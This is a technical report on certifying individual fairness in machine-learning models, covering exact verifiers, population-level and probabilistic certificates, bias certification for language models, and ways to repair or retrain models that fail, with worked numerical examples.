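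Shrinking all the votes equally doesn't change which side has more, but it can change the decision because such classifiers normally also add a constant. If the votes add up to 0.5 and the constant is −0.4, an applicant coded 0 scores 0.1 and is approved, while an otherwise identical applicant coded 1 scores about −0.1 and is rejected. A bank could avoid this by deleting the column, or by entering zero for every applicant during both training and decision-making.

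John and colleagues also ran a random tester on their six German Credit models, with 50,000 samples. It found no counterexamples, but the verifier had proved that two of the models were biased, a linear one in just under four minutes and an RBF one in under ten seconds. If the samples were independent, the test result suggests that violations make up less than about 0.006% of the space the tester sampled. That is surprisingly little for a linear model, where changing a feature with any appreciable weight changes the decision for everyone in a band around the cut-off. Either the feature's weight was tiny or the tester sampled badly, and the bank could not have determined which from the test result alone.

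### Score gaps in neural networks

Benussi and colleagues extended the two-copy problem to neural networks, using the mixed-integer encoding from the previous section. That encoding is exact for ReLU units, but a network that outputs a probability usually ends with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a raw number into a value between 0 and 1. A local check on labels can ignore the sigmoid and compare the raw number with a cut-off, but a global check on score gaps has to include it, because the gap in probability depends on where the two raw outputs lie as well as how far apart they are. Raw outputs of −0.5 and 0.5 give probabilities about 0.24 apart, while 4 and 5 give probabilities only about 0.01 apart.

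Benussi and colleagues therefore enclose the curve between two chains of straight segments. They cut the curve into pieces that each bend in only one direction, then bound each piece with a chord on one side and a tangent on the other. With 32 grid points, the largest error is around 0.00001. The same approach works for other common activation functions.

The Mahalanobis metric needs its own treatment, because the set of similar people is a tilted ellipsoid. The method rotates the axes to line up with it. Along each new axis, two similar people can differ by at most ε/√λ, where λ is the weight that the metric gives to that direction. Take the earlier metric for income and savings with a correlation of 0.8, and let ε = 0.1. The limit is 0.134 along the direction in which both rise together, and 0.045 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. (The paper's final formulation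 prints ε² where its own derivation gives ε. This looks like a misprint, but anyone who copied it with ε = 0.2 would search a box one-fifth of the proper width and could issue false certificates.)

These limits describe a tilted box around the ellipsoid, with corners that extend beyond it. With two features, a pair at a corner is 1.4 times as far apart as ε allows. With 40 directions that affect the distance, it can be 6.3 times as far apart, so the δ that the method proves may be much too high.

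The solver can stop at any time and still return something useful. If it stops after showing that the maximum lies between 0.12 and 0.18, the upper bound is a valid certificate for δ = 0.18. The lower bound does not yet prove that the model has a gap of 0.12, because it applies to the enlarged problem. To prove that, someone has to check that the two people in the pair behind the bound really are within ε, and run the network on both.

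Most of the networks in the experiments had one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 units, and the solver had three minutes for each. Benussi and colleagues also tried networks with two layers of up to 2,048 units. They still got useful bounds for larger networks, but δ rose with network size, which they attribute mainly to the time limit.

Removing sensitive features is generally not enough, as the postcode example showed. Benussi and colleagues take as confirmation their finding that δ exceeded 0.5 once ε reached 0.25 in networks trained without those features, but this number is weak evidence. It is a computed upper bound, not a gap they measured between the network's outputs for two people. Even an exact figure would not show discrimination by itself, because the income-only score in the earlier table reaches 0.50 at ε = 0.25 without using group or any proxy for it.

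### Tools that compare labels

Most other global verifiers for neural networks check whether a change in a protected attribute can change the label. Libra, which Urban and colleagues published in 2020, divides the input space into regions and works forwards and backwards through the network to find regions where the protected attribute could affect the result. It does not return counterexamples. According to Kim and colleagues, it takes several hours for a network with 20 hidden units, even on several processors.

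*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. The formula describes two copies of the network giving different labels to two people who differ only in protected attributes. On its own, the solver settled only one of the paper's 25 networks within 30 hours.

The tool Fairify makes the problem smaller in two ways. It divides the input space into parts, 16,000 for the Adult data, using divisions such as ten-year age bands combined with ranges of other features. Within each part, it then removes units that always output zero. In one example, this removed 86% of the network without changing any of its predictions.

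If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes units that stayed at zero in 1,000 simulated runs and look unimportant. This step can change the model, so any resulting proof applies to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the organisation use the reduced network instead of the original. That would be awkward because different parts of the input space may have different reduced networks.

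Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes. With smaller parts and an hour each, it settled three more, and three stayed undecided. All 22 verdicts were counterexamples, so it certified no network over its whole input space. The counterexample pairs can be improbable, and one consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

Fairify can also allow small differences in unprotected features, or restrict the check to a particular population, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. When Biswas and Rajan let one additional feature vary, Fairify settled 21 or 22 of the 25 networks within an hour, depending on the feature.

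Khedr and Shoukry run CertiFair separately on each combination of categorical values and report the share of combinations with no counterexample. Their networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. With ordinary training, and with only the protected attribute allowed to differ within a pair, the certified share was 1.8% for Adult, 14.8% for German Credit, 34.2% for Law School and 47.2% for COMPAS. The number of combinations is also a problem, because adding a feature with ten categories multiplies it by ten.

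Kim and colleagues built FairQuant to avoid most of this work. It takes a region of the input space and uses interval bounds to calculate two ranges of outputs, one for each value of the protected attribute. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cut-off, everyone in the region gets the same label as their counterpart. If the ranges lie on opposite sides, everyone gets a different label from their counterpart. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region along the feature that seems to affect the output most and repeats the check on each part.

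In the toy hiring model from the start of this report, the first attempt gives outputs from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include the cut-off of zero, so this attempt certifies no pairs. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.00 to 2.36 for men. Both are above zero, so every applicant with those scores gets a yes, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs.

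Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and seven new ones, with a 30-minute limit. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32. The next table shows some of the results, as shares of the input space.

| Network | Input features | Hidden units | Undecided by Fairify | FairQuant's time | Certified by FairQuant | Undecided by FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 96.2% | 71 s | 87.0% | 13.0% |
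| German Credit | 20 | 50 | 100% | 10 s | 32.7% | 67.3% |
| German Credit | 20 | 124 | 100% | 1 s | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Adult | 13 | 24 | almost 100% | 3 s | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Adult | 13 | 128 | 100% | 4 min | 19.1% | 80.9% |
| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 | 100% | 101 s | 97.6% | 0% |

FairQuant is much faster than Fairify, but its result on the 10,000-unit network is weaker evidence of scalability than it seems. The remaining 2.4% of the network's input space is provably unfair and corresponds to 15 counterexamples, or 0.16% each. That suggests the space has only about 625 combinations of unprotected features, few enough that one could run the network on every pair.

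The number of features appears to matter more than the number of units. FairQuant splits a region at most 20 times, which is too few to halve each of the 12 unprotected features in the Adult data twice. It also compares the two people's score ranges without using the fact that they share their other features. If a model does not use the protected attribute, every pair has identical scores, but FairQuant still cannot certify a region where scores fall on both sides of the cut-off, because both ranges include the cut-off. A verifier that used the shared features could certify that region immediately.

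The undecided share is therefore not an estimate of unfairness, but it doesn't mean the undecided regions are probably fair either, since FairQuant found a counterexample in 71,012 separate regions of the 128-unit Adult network. A high certified share also needs checking, because the German Credit network with 99.8% certified was right in 69.3% of cases, slightly less often than a model that called everyone a good risk.

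### Tree ensembles

Many practitioners prefer tree ensembles to neural networks for data in tables. Each decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 300, and ends with a number. The ensemble combines the numbers from all its trees into one output. Every combination of paths through the trees defines a box of inputs, and all inputs in a box get the same output.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with three small trees that predict loan eligibility from income, race and age. The trees have three, four and two paths, which makes 24 combinations, each defining a box of inputs. One box contains everybody with an income from 300 to 600, a race code of 0 or 1, and an age below 50, and the model predicts with 91% confidence that they are eligible. A global check has to look for two boxes that have different labels and contain people who count as similar to each other.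 The check doesn't need to approximate curves, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred trees with eight paths each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, although many of these contradict themselves and contain nobody.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes the verification problem as NP-complete. Its program, Veritas, returns upper and lower bounds when it can't find the exact answer in time. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) gives a method for proving, over the whole input space, that changing only the protected attributes does not change the label. An earlier fairness verifier for trees covered only particular test cases.

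### The limits in 2026

Recent papers still treat scale as the main obstacle. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes FairQuant as more scalable and precise than Fairify, and DeepGemini, another SMT-based tool, as limited in scale. Kim and colleagues report that the largest networks used to test DeepGemini had around 250 hidden units. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a search for counterexamples that can also prove fairness if it exhausts every possibility under an exact encoding, but it also reports limits on scale. The 2026 fairness results from Tumlin and colleagues cover only one person at a time.

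None of these tools can certify every pair of inputs for a language model, an image classifier or a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. Biswas and Rajan limited Fairify to fully connected ReLU networks on tabular data, and said that images and text would require a different approach. Size is one obstacle, and describing the inputs is another. A table with a dozen columns has a clear set of valid inputs, and a few inequalities can define which pairs are similar. Nobody has an equally simple description of all valid loan applications written in ordinary English, or of which ones count as similar.

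## Certificates for a population or with high probability

A bank may have to settle for a weaker guarantee than a proof about every pair of similar inputs. Its model may be too large for an exact solver, or a supplier may show the bank only the model's outputs. The worst case may also involve people who don't exist, like the three-year-old billionaire from earlier. The bank can instead prove something about an average over people, or make a claim that has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

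### An average over nearby populations

Wicker and colleagues bound the average of Δ(x), the largest gap between a person's output and that of anyone similar. Next year's applicants will differ from last year's, so the bound also has to hold for populations somewhat unlike the bank's data. The measure of "somewhat" is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the people in one population to turn it into the other. (Another name for it is the earthmover distance, which also has a use in comparing groups.)

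Suppose the data contain n people with features x₁, …, xₙ, and person i moves by φᵢ. In the simplest version, the certificate covers every set of moves with

(‖φ₁‖ + … + ‖φₙ‖) / n ≤ γ

and states that the average of Δ(xᵢ + φᵢ) is at most δ for all of them. The radius γ works like a shared budget. With 1,000 people and γ = 0.1 the total is 100, so everybody can move by 0.1, or 100 people can move by 1 while the rest stay put.

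Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for one person, so Wicker and colleagues calculate an upper bound. For each person, they enclose all similar people in a box with sides parallel to the feature axes. They then use interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs over the whole box, without splitting it. This takes about as much work as running the network twice, whereas an exact solver's work can grow exponentially.

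The bound is looser, though, because the box also contains people who don't count as similar and interval arithmetic adds error. For the small network from the section on local certificates, the method would give a gap of 0.4 when the true gap is zero.

The method enlarges the boxes to cover the moves. If person i moves by φᵢ, the moved person and everyone similar to them are within ε + ‖φᵢ‖ of where person i started. The remaining problem is how to divide the budget to make the average gap as large as possible.

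That search has to find the division that gives the highest figure, because a lower figure could make the certificate false. Wicker and colleagues argue that known algorithms get within a bounded error of the maximum. They also compared their algorithm with a nearly exhaustive calculation for 50 people, using 15 combinations of dataset and training method. In six of the 15, the algorithm's answer was too low, by up to 0.033, when a typical value was about 0.3. They consider errors of this size acceptable. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a certificate should never give a figure that is too low, so a careful bank would add a margin.

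In the main experiments, networks with two hidden layers of 256 units used US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has a job or has health insurance. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and 1,000 people from the test data, networks trained without the gender column had bounds of 0.999 or 1.000, which are uninformative because the outputs are probabilities. The paper's strictest fairness training method reduced the bounds to between 0.042 and 0.071 but lowered accuracy by between 4 and 9.5 percentage points.

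Wicker and colleagues also trained networks of up to 4,096 units in under an hour on a laptop, whereas the exact approach of Benussi and colleagues took up to ten hours for 64 units on a machine with several graphics processors. The bounds get looser as networks grow, so a worse bound for a larger network doesn't show that it is less fair. They also get looser as γ grows. For a network with two layers of 16 units, once γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the upper bound was almost ten times the worst average that a direct search could find.

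Wicker and colleagues suggest choosing γ based on real differences between populations. For models trained on Californians and meant for other states, they measured the distances between pairs of states and set γ to the upper quartile, which was 0.15 for the employment data and 0.4 for the health insurance data. A quarter of the pairs of states are therefore further apart than γ.

The people in the data are also only a sample. For an average to be within τ of its true value with probability 1 − λ, the paper requires at least

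n = ln(2/λ) / (2τ²)

people. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 people, and the 1,000 in the experiments give 0.043. The best bound, 0.042 for the income model, could therefore be about 0.085 for the population behind the sample.

### What the average tells one person

The average gap can be low even if a few people have large gaps, so an individual applicant learns very little from such a certificate. It also gives small groups little protection. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority, the average gap among them could be 0.84 without breaking a bound of 0.042 on the average over all applicants.

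An applicant who wants to know about their own case still needs a local certificate. The method produces one along the way, because it first bounds the gap for each person separately. That step is fast enough to run while the applicant waits, but the bound may be too loose to help.

### Smoothing the predictions

A bank can also change the model so that the proof becomes easy. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) do this with randomised smoothing, which Peychev and colleagues later adapted to images. The smoothed model runs the original model many times on an application, adding new random noise each time, and outputs the share of runs that gave each answer.

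With one feature, the proof is short. Suppose the metric is √w × |x − x′| and the noise is normally distributed with variance 1/(2πw), so its density peaks at √w. Moving an applicant by a small amount t changes the probability of a yes by at most t times this peak, or √w × t, which is the distance under the metric. The proof doesn't depend on the original model, so the bound holds however large or erratic that model is.

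Suppose the bank approves incomes of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and the metric is the difference in income, so w = 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.4. An applicant with an income of 0.5 has a 50% chance of approval, and one with 0.6 has about a 60% chance, but someone with the highest possible income is still rejected about 10% of the time. For a single feature, adding noise to income is the same as drawing the cut-off at random, and the limit on the noise density matches the one Zuo and Khalili found for random cut-offs.

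Yeom and Fredrikson prove the result for any number of features and any weighted distance. The guarantee is global, has the Lipschitz form, and requires no access to the model's weights. But like the image certificates, it covers only the smoothed model.

A computer can average over only finitely many noisy copies, so the guarantee is approximate in practice. Yeom and Fredrikson ran the original model 100,000 times per person. With that many runs, the gap in outputs for any given pair has at most a 0.00018 probability of exceeding the distance by more than 0.01. This bound applies to each pair separately, so among the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 applicants form, up to 9,000 could be expected to exceed the limit.

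The bank also loses the guarantee if it turns the smoothed probabilities into decisions with a cut-off. To keep it, the bank has to use the probability itself, for instance to set an interest rate or run a lottery.

The weights also need to be chosen carefully. A weight of zero requires infinite noise, so the bank has to drop the group column to ignore group entirely. In their experiments, Yeom and Fredrikson made the weights proportional to those of a linear model trained on the same data. For the loan score, this would give group a positive weight, and the smoothed model could pass while treating the two groups differently. They suggest having people judge whether the metric is reasonable. Reviewers would notice an explicit weight on group but could easily miss a proxy.

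Smoothing did little harm to accuracy in the experiments, which used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. On a set of brain recordings, the unsmoothed network detected seizures with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a linear model. Smoothing with normally distributed noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three metrics. On the other three datasets (income, reoffending and Chicago police risk scores), the unsmoothed network was within 1.5 points of the linear model. The network was therefore much more accurate only at detecting seizures, the task where fairness between people matters least. For the other tasks, a bank or court could use the linear model and certify it exactly.

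### Testing for unfairness

An auditor who has a sample of people with known outcomes can run a significance test. The test in *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) starts a search from each person in the sample. The search follows the model's gradient towards inputs where its prediction gets worse, with a penalty for moving away from the person under the similarity metric. After a fixed number of steps, the search stops and the auditor divides the model's loss at the end by its loss at the start.

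The hypothesis under test is that the average ratio is at most 1.25. Maity and colleagues take this figure from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, which says that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The auditor rejects the hypothesis, and so declares the model unfair, if

average ratio − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n > 1.25.

Suppose the sample has 400 people and the ratios have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the average is 1.40, the left-hand side is 1.30 and the model fails. If the average is 1.30, the left-hand side is 1.20 and the model passes, even though the best estimate of its ratio, 1.30, is above the limit.

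In large samples, the test wrongly rejects a model that meets the limit at most 5% of the time. This protects the bank from a false accusation, but applicants have no similar protection against an unfair model passing. A pass may only mean that the sample was small or the search was poor, although Maity and colleagues describe the test as a way to certify fair behaviour. They acknowledge that the test can detect only what its search finds, a problem that more data would not fix.

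The ratio can also mislead. With the usual logarithmic loss, a fall in the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 98% doubles the loss, while a fall from 60% to 50%, which is ten times as large and more likely to change a decision, multiplies it by only 1.36. Another version of the test avoids this problem by comparing error rates before and after the search. Both versions follow the model's gradient, so they don't suit an auditor who can see only the outputs.

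### Language models

For a language model, the neighbourhood is a family of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. An early version of the best-known work on the subject, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), rules out the methods described so far because exact verifiers need the model's weights and do not scale, and smoothing would take orders of magnitude more computation per answer. It also calls checking all inputs futile because some prompt will always produce a biased answer, so the practical question is how often this happens.

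Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certify language models by sampling. They start with a pair of prompts, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. They draw a random prefix, put it in front of both prompts, and run the model on each. A program called a bias detector compares the two answers. After 50 draws, a standard formula (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased pair of answers, with 95% confidence.

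The researchers drew the prefixes from three distributions. The first was random strings of 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The second was random mixtures based on known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's safety training. The third, used only for open models, was a jailbreak's internal numerical form with noise added. The researchers used 250 pairs of prompts about professions, which differed by gender, and 48 pairs about stereotypes, which differed by race. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds for seven of the nine models.

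| Model | Professions, random prefix | Professions, jailbreak mixture | Stereotypes, random prefix | Stereotypes, jailbreak mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.93–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.93–1.0 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.92–1.0 | 0.60–0.83 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.73–0.93 |
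| Llama 2 13B | 0.93–1.0 | 0.91–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.93–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 | 0.71–0.92 | 0.92–1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92–1.0 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.91–1.0 | 0.85–0.99 |

The other two were the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. All nine models date from 2023 and 2024 and have long been superseded, so these figures are not evidence about current ones. But the results depended heavily on the distribution. On the profession prompts, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without a prefix and 99.9% with one fixed jailbreak. The range for random mixtures was 80% to 96%, so a benchmark with a fixed list of prompts would have missed the problem.

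Some of the good results come from models that refused to answer, because refusing both prompts counts as unbiased. Similarly, a bank that rejects every applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

### What 50 clean samples prove

Few loan applicants begin their letters with a jailbreak, so a bank would want a different distribution. It could draw 50 of its own applications at random, change the group mentioned in each, and compare the model's decisions. Suppose all 50 pairs match. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The bank can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves

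p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

With 95% confidence, fewer than about 5.8% of such pairs get different decisions. Chaudhary and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives 7.1% for the same data. No lower bound in the table is above 0.93 because even a perfect model could not get a higher one with 50 samples.

For a large bank, a limit of 5.8% is a weak guarantee, since it could mean 5,800 violations in 100,000 applications. The bank needs 299 clean samples to get the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. One violation among 50 samples raises the limit to 9.1%.

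The samples must also be independent draws from the distribution that the bank cares about. Fifty rewordings of one application don't count as 50 independent samples, and a sample of salaried applicants proves nothing about the self-employed. Even when the sampling is done correctly, the violations may all fall on one group of people. If the model mistreats every applicant who mentions a disability, and 4% of applicants do, a random sample of 50 has a 13% chance of missing all of them.

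Free text adds another source of error, because somebody has to decide whether two answers differ in a way that matters. A bank that compares approvals and refusals doesn't have this problem. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their bias detector for the profession prompts with human judgements of 490 pairs of answers. When it reported bias, people agreed 93% of the time, but it found only half of the pairs that people considered biased. If it misses half of all biased pairs, 50 samples in which it finds no bias put an upper bound of about 12% on the true rate, instead of 5.8%. The researchers accept that their bounds are probably too favourable.

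The same kind of comparison is only a test if it lacks a stated distribution and a confidence level. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a tool that generates pairs of prompts and reports a fairness bug whenever the answers differ in meaning by more than a threshold.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the group

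Language models often change their answers when a question is only reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) put 919 medical questions to DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it in 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

They then repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. Against a baseline of paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. The method can still detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

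A model violates individual fairness if a patient would get different advice as a man, whatever the cause, even if a paraphrase also changes the advice. The effect of paraphrasing still matters when choosing a remedy, because a model that reacts to any rewording needs to become more stable in general, and training aimed at gender alone may achieve little.

A language model usually draws its answer at random, but Dwork and colleagues' definition compares probabilities, not single draws. Suppose two applicants who differ only in group each have a 90% chance of approval. The model treats them identically, but their answers will differ 18% of the time, and a certificate based on mismatched answers would count these as violations. An auditor can avoid this by running each prompt many times to estimate the probabilities, or by comparing the probabilities directly if the model provides them. Yang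 and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities were also far better at detecting small effects than counts of changed answers.

The group that developed the bias certificates later offered a way to combine proof and sampling. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, which can express the earlier certificates in a standard form. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models. That is reasonable for a model that outsiders can only query, but it doesn't justify settling for sampling with a small loan model that an exact verifier can handle.

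In one privacy experiment, they used a verifier to bound the probabilities of a model's possible answers to each prompt, and sampled only the prompts, not the answers. The experiment showed, with 95% confidence, that the 4B version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. A fairness certificate built this way could compare the two applicants' approval probabilities, so a chance difference between their sampled answers would no longer count as bias.

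## Repairing or retraining a model that fails

A failed check may produce a real pair of similar people whom the model treats differently, or only a bound that is too high. In the second case, the model may not need repair.

### Reading the counterexamples

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* includes a small network that has both a real violation and an artefact. Each applicant has a protected attribute a, between 0 and 8, and another feature b, between −1 and 1. Everyone within those ranges counts as similar. The network computes

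h₁ = ReLU(a + 6b), h₂ = ReLU(a − 6b), score = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

and approves scores of zero or above. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 0 scores 0.2 and gets a yes. Interval arithmetic shows that h₁ and h₂ can each reach 14, so it puts the lowest score at −1.8. No applicant scores that low, because h₁ reaches 14 only when a = 8 and b = 1, and h₂ is then 2. But that applicant scores −0.6 and gets a no, so the violation is real.

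If the constant is 1.7 instead of 1, interval arithmetic gives a lowest score of −1.1, which still looks like a failure. But the true minimum is 0.1, so everyone gets a yes and the model needs no repair. To tell the two cases apart, the owner has to run the pair behind the bound through the model, as described earlier. If the outputs agree, the next step is to use a tighter verifier.

A real pair may still be rare. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, a paper from December 2025, gives a way to measure how much the model's scores for one person vary with the protected values. Its tool, HyFair, keeps the person's unprotected features fixed and runs the model with every combination of protected values. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bands 0.05 wide and counts how many bands the scores fall into. If the count is k, the model is "k-discriminant" for that person. A count of 20 means that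 changing only the protected values can move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

HyFair first uses a mixed-integer solver on two copies of the network to find an ordinary counterexample. It then searches randomly from that counterexample for people with higher counts, and returns to the solver when the random search gets stuck. The researchers tried it on 20 networks that predict either income or whether a bank's client will accept an offer. In the 12 income networks, the highest counts were between about 16 and 20.

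The results also show that two networks can differ greatly in how often they violate fairness but little in how severely. A random search found violations in 0.4% of the cases it tried on one income network and 99% on another, but the highest counts were similar, at 16 and 20. The owner of the first network might look for a local fault, while the second plainly needs retraining.

The count is a limited measure of severity. With only two groups it can never exceed 2, even if one group scores 0.01 and the other 0.99, so it suits attributes with many values, such as age. The paper also treats two of the bank networks as certified because the solver found no counterexample, but those certificates are not safe to rely on, because the paper reports that Fairify found counterexamples in both. In one of these networks the scores fell into about five bands, so the 0.05 tolerance cannot explain the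 disagreement.

To explain a cluster, HyFair generates 5,000 variations of the person, marks the 5% with the highest counts, and trains a decision tree to separate them from the rest. It keeps a rule only if breaking the rule lowers the average count substantially. For one income network, the rule covered people who worked between about 39 and 64 hours a week, were not living with a spouse, had capital gains of at most $11,000, and met some conditions on employer and country.

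The researchers used these rules in two ways. They retrained the networks on the counterexamples, which lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points but often made the worst cases worse. In one bank network, the share of violations in the search fell from 16% to 2.6%, while the highest count rose from 6 to 9. They also stopped the original networks from making decisions about anyone who matched a rule. In one income network, this cut the share of violations from 71% to 0.3%, but the people excluded still need a decision made another way.

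### Deleting the protected attribute

Most owners will first try deleting the protected column, which takes almost no work. Under the metric that lets only the protected attribute vary, this immediately proves the model individually fair, because similar people then have identical inputs.

The proof does not cover proxies such as the postcode in the loan example. In the Adult data, deleting sex leaves a "relationship" column with the values "husband" and "wife". Deletion also does little when similar people can differ in other features. When Benussi and colleagues deleted sex and race from the Adult data, the smallest δ they could certify was still 0.848 on average, for people up to 0.2 apart under their Mahalanobis metric. To lower that figure, the owner has to change how the model responds to the remaining features.

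### Training on the worst similar person

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, present a method called SenSR that builds the search for unfair treatment into training. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of people from the training data.
2. For each person, follow the model's gradient to an input where its prediction is worse, while keeping the person's true outcome. Moving carries a penalty of λ times the squared distance under the similarity metric.
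3. Raise λ if the average squared distance exceeds a fixed budget, and lower it if not.
4. Update the model's weights using the moved people in place of the originals.

Suppose the metric gives postcode no weight, and the loan model adds 0.1 to the score for postcode 1. The search can change a defaulter's postcode to 1 without adding any distance under the metric, and the change raises the model's predicted chance of repayment. Training on that version lowers the model's weight on postcode. If the weight became negative, the search would move applicants who repaid into postcode 1, and training would raise the weight again. The weight ends up close to zero because any other value lets the search increase the model's loss by changing the postcode.

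Yurochkin and colleagues describe SenSR as provably training fair models, but their proof covers the average loss over a population, and they acknowledge that their test detects only aggregate violations. The model can still treat a few people very differently from others like them. The gradient search may also miss the worst input. A model trained this way therefore still needs a verifier.

Benussi and colleagues replaced the gradient search with exact optimisation. For each training person x, a mixed-integer solver finds the similar input x* whose score differs most from x's, and training minimises

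λ × ordinary loss + (1 − λ) × |f(x) − f(x*)|.

Here λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. They kept it at 1 for the first half of training to let the network learn the task, then lowered it to 0.5. The search is exact only for the people in the training data and the current weights, which change at the next update. The certificate comes from a separate global check on the finished network.

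These results date from 2022, and the networks were small. On the Adult data, with one layer of 100 units and ε = 0.2, the check certified a gap of 0.0007 for the network trained with the exact method, compared with 0.042 for the same network trained with SenSR. The exact method took nine hours in that case. Across the main experiments, it averaged about three hours, ranging from nine minutes to almost twelve hours, while SenSR took between 3 and 22 seconds. A bank that trains a loan model once a year can easily wait three hours. The method becomes impractical if the solver has to handle a much larger network at every step.

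### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

In August 2025, Zhang and Sun proposed avoiding the final check by starting from a fair network and keeping it fair throughout. They use the narrow definition of similarity, in which two people may differ only in sensitive attributes.

They begin with random weights close to zero, such as ±0.000045, and run Fairify on the untrained network. Fairify certified all six starting networks, in 2 to 38 minutes each. This is much less impressive than certifying a trained model. The starting network for income was right 75.4% of the time, about the share of people who earn less than $50,000, so it probably gave everyone the same answer.

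Training then uses randomised response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each time the algorithm uses a person's record, it keeps the person's true group with some probability and otherwise substitutes another group at random. Zhang and Sun choose the probability so that the expected effect of group on the relevant weight updates is zero. They conclude that every updated network remains fair and that the final one does not need to be verified.

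The proof does not support that conclusion, because it shows at most that an update preserves fairness on average, and it uses a linear approximation that holds only for very small steps. Suppose the loan model codes the groups as −1 and +1 and starts with a weight of zero on group, and a fair coin decides which group the algorithm sees for each person. Each person then pushes the weight up or down with equal probability, so the expected push is zero. But a batch has 64 people, and early in training, when the pushes are about equal in size, they cancel only if exactly 32 go each way, which happens in about 10% of batches. In the rest, the weight moves away from zero, and some pair of applicants near the cut-off who differ only in group can get different answers.

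Later updates tend to push the weight back, since a random column predicts nothing. Violations should therefore be rare, which fits what Zhang and Sun found. When they changed the sensitive attribute of every person in the test data, no prediction changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. However, they did not run Fairify on the trained networks, so those networks have no certificate in the sense used here.

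They also did not compare their method with deleting the column, the most obvious alternative. Under their definition, deletion gives a complete one-line proof of fairness, and a model trained with a scrambled column learns little from that column anyway. Their method is fast, though. A hundred passes through the census data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds.

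### Repairing the finished network

An owner who bought the model, or who no longer has the training data, may be unable to retrain it. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, from May 2026, describes ProF, a tool that repairs a model using data on only 100 people, plus a few hundred training records.

For each of the 100 people, ProF calculates the range of values that each unit in the last hidden layer can take across that person's neighbourhood. It then adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow these ranges, while a second term in the loss preserves accuracy on the training records. This reduces unfairness but doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is fair.

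The guarantee comes from the second stage, which changes only the final layer. A solver looks for the smallest total change in that layer's weights and constant that puts each person's whole neighbourhood on one side of the cut-off. One 0-or-1 variable for each person in the repair set determines which side, so the number of integer variables does not depend on the network's size. The unknown weights multiply the unknown unit values, which a mixed-integer linear solver cannot handle directly, so ProF rewrites each worst case using linear programming duality.

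In the small network from the start of this section, tighter bounds also allow a smaller repair. If the solver has to protect against h₁ = h₂ = 14, it must shrink both weights from 0.1 to 0.036. ProF keeps track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on a and b, which limits their sum to 19.6, so the weights need to fall only to 0.051. The true maximum of the sum is 16, so 0.0625 would have been enough. In the experiments, the version with looser bounds made larger changes and produced less accurate models.

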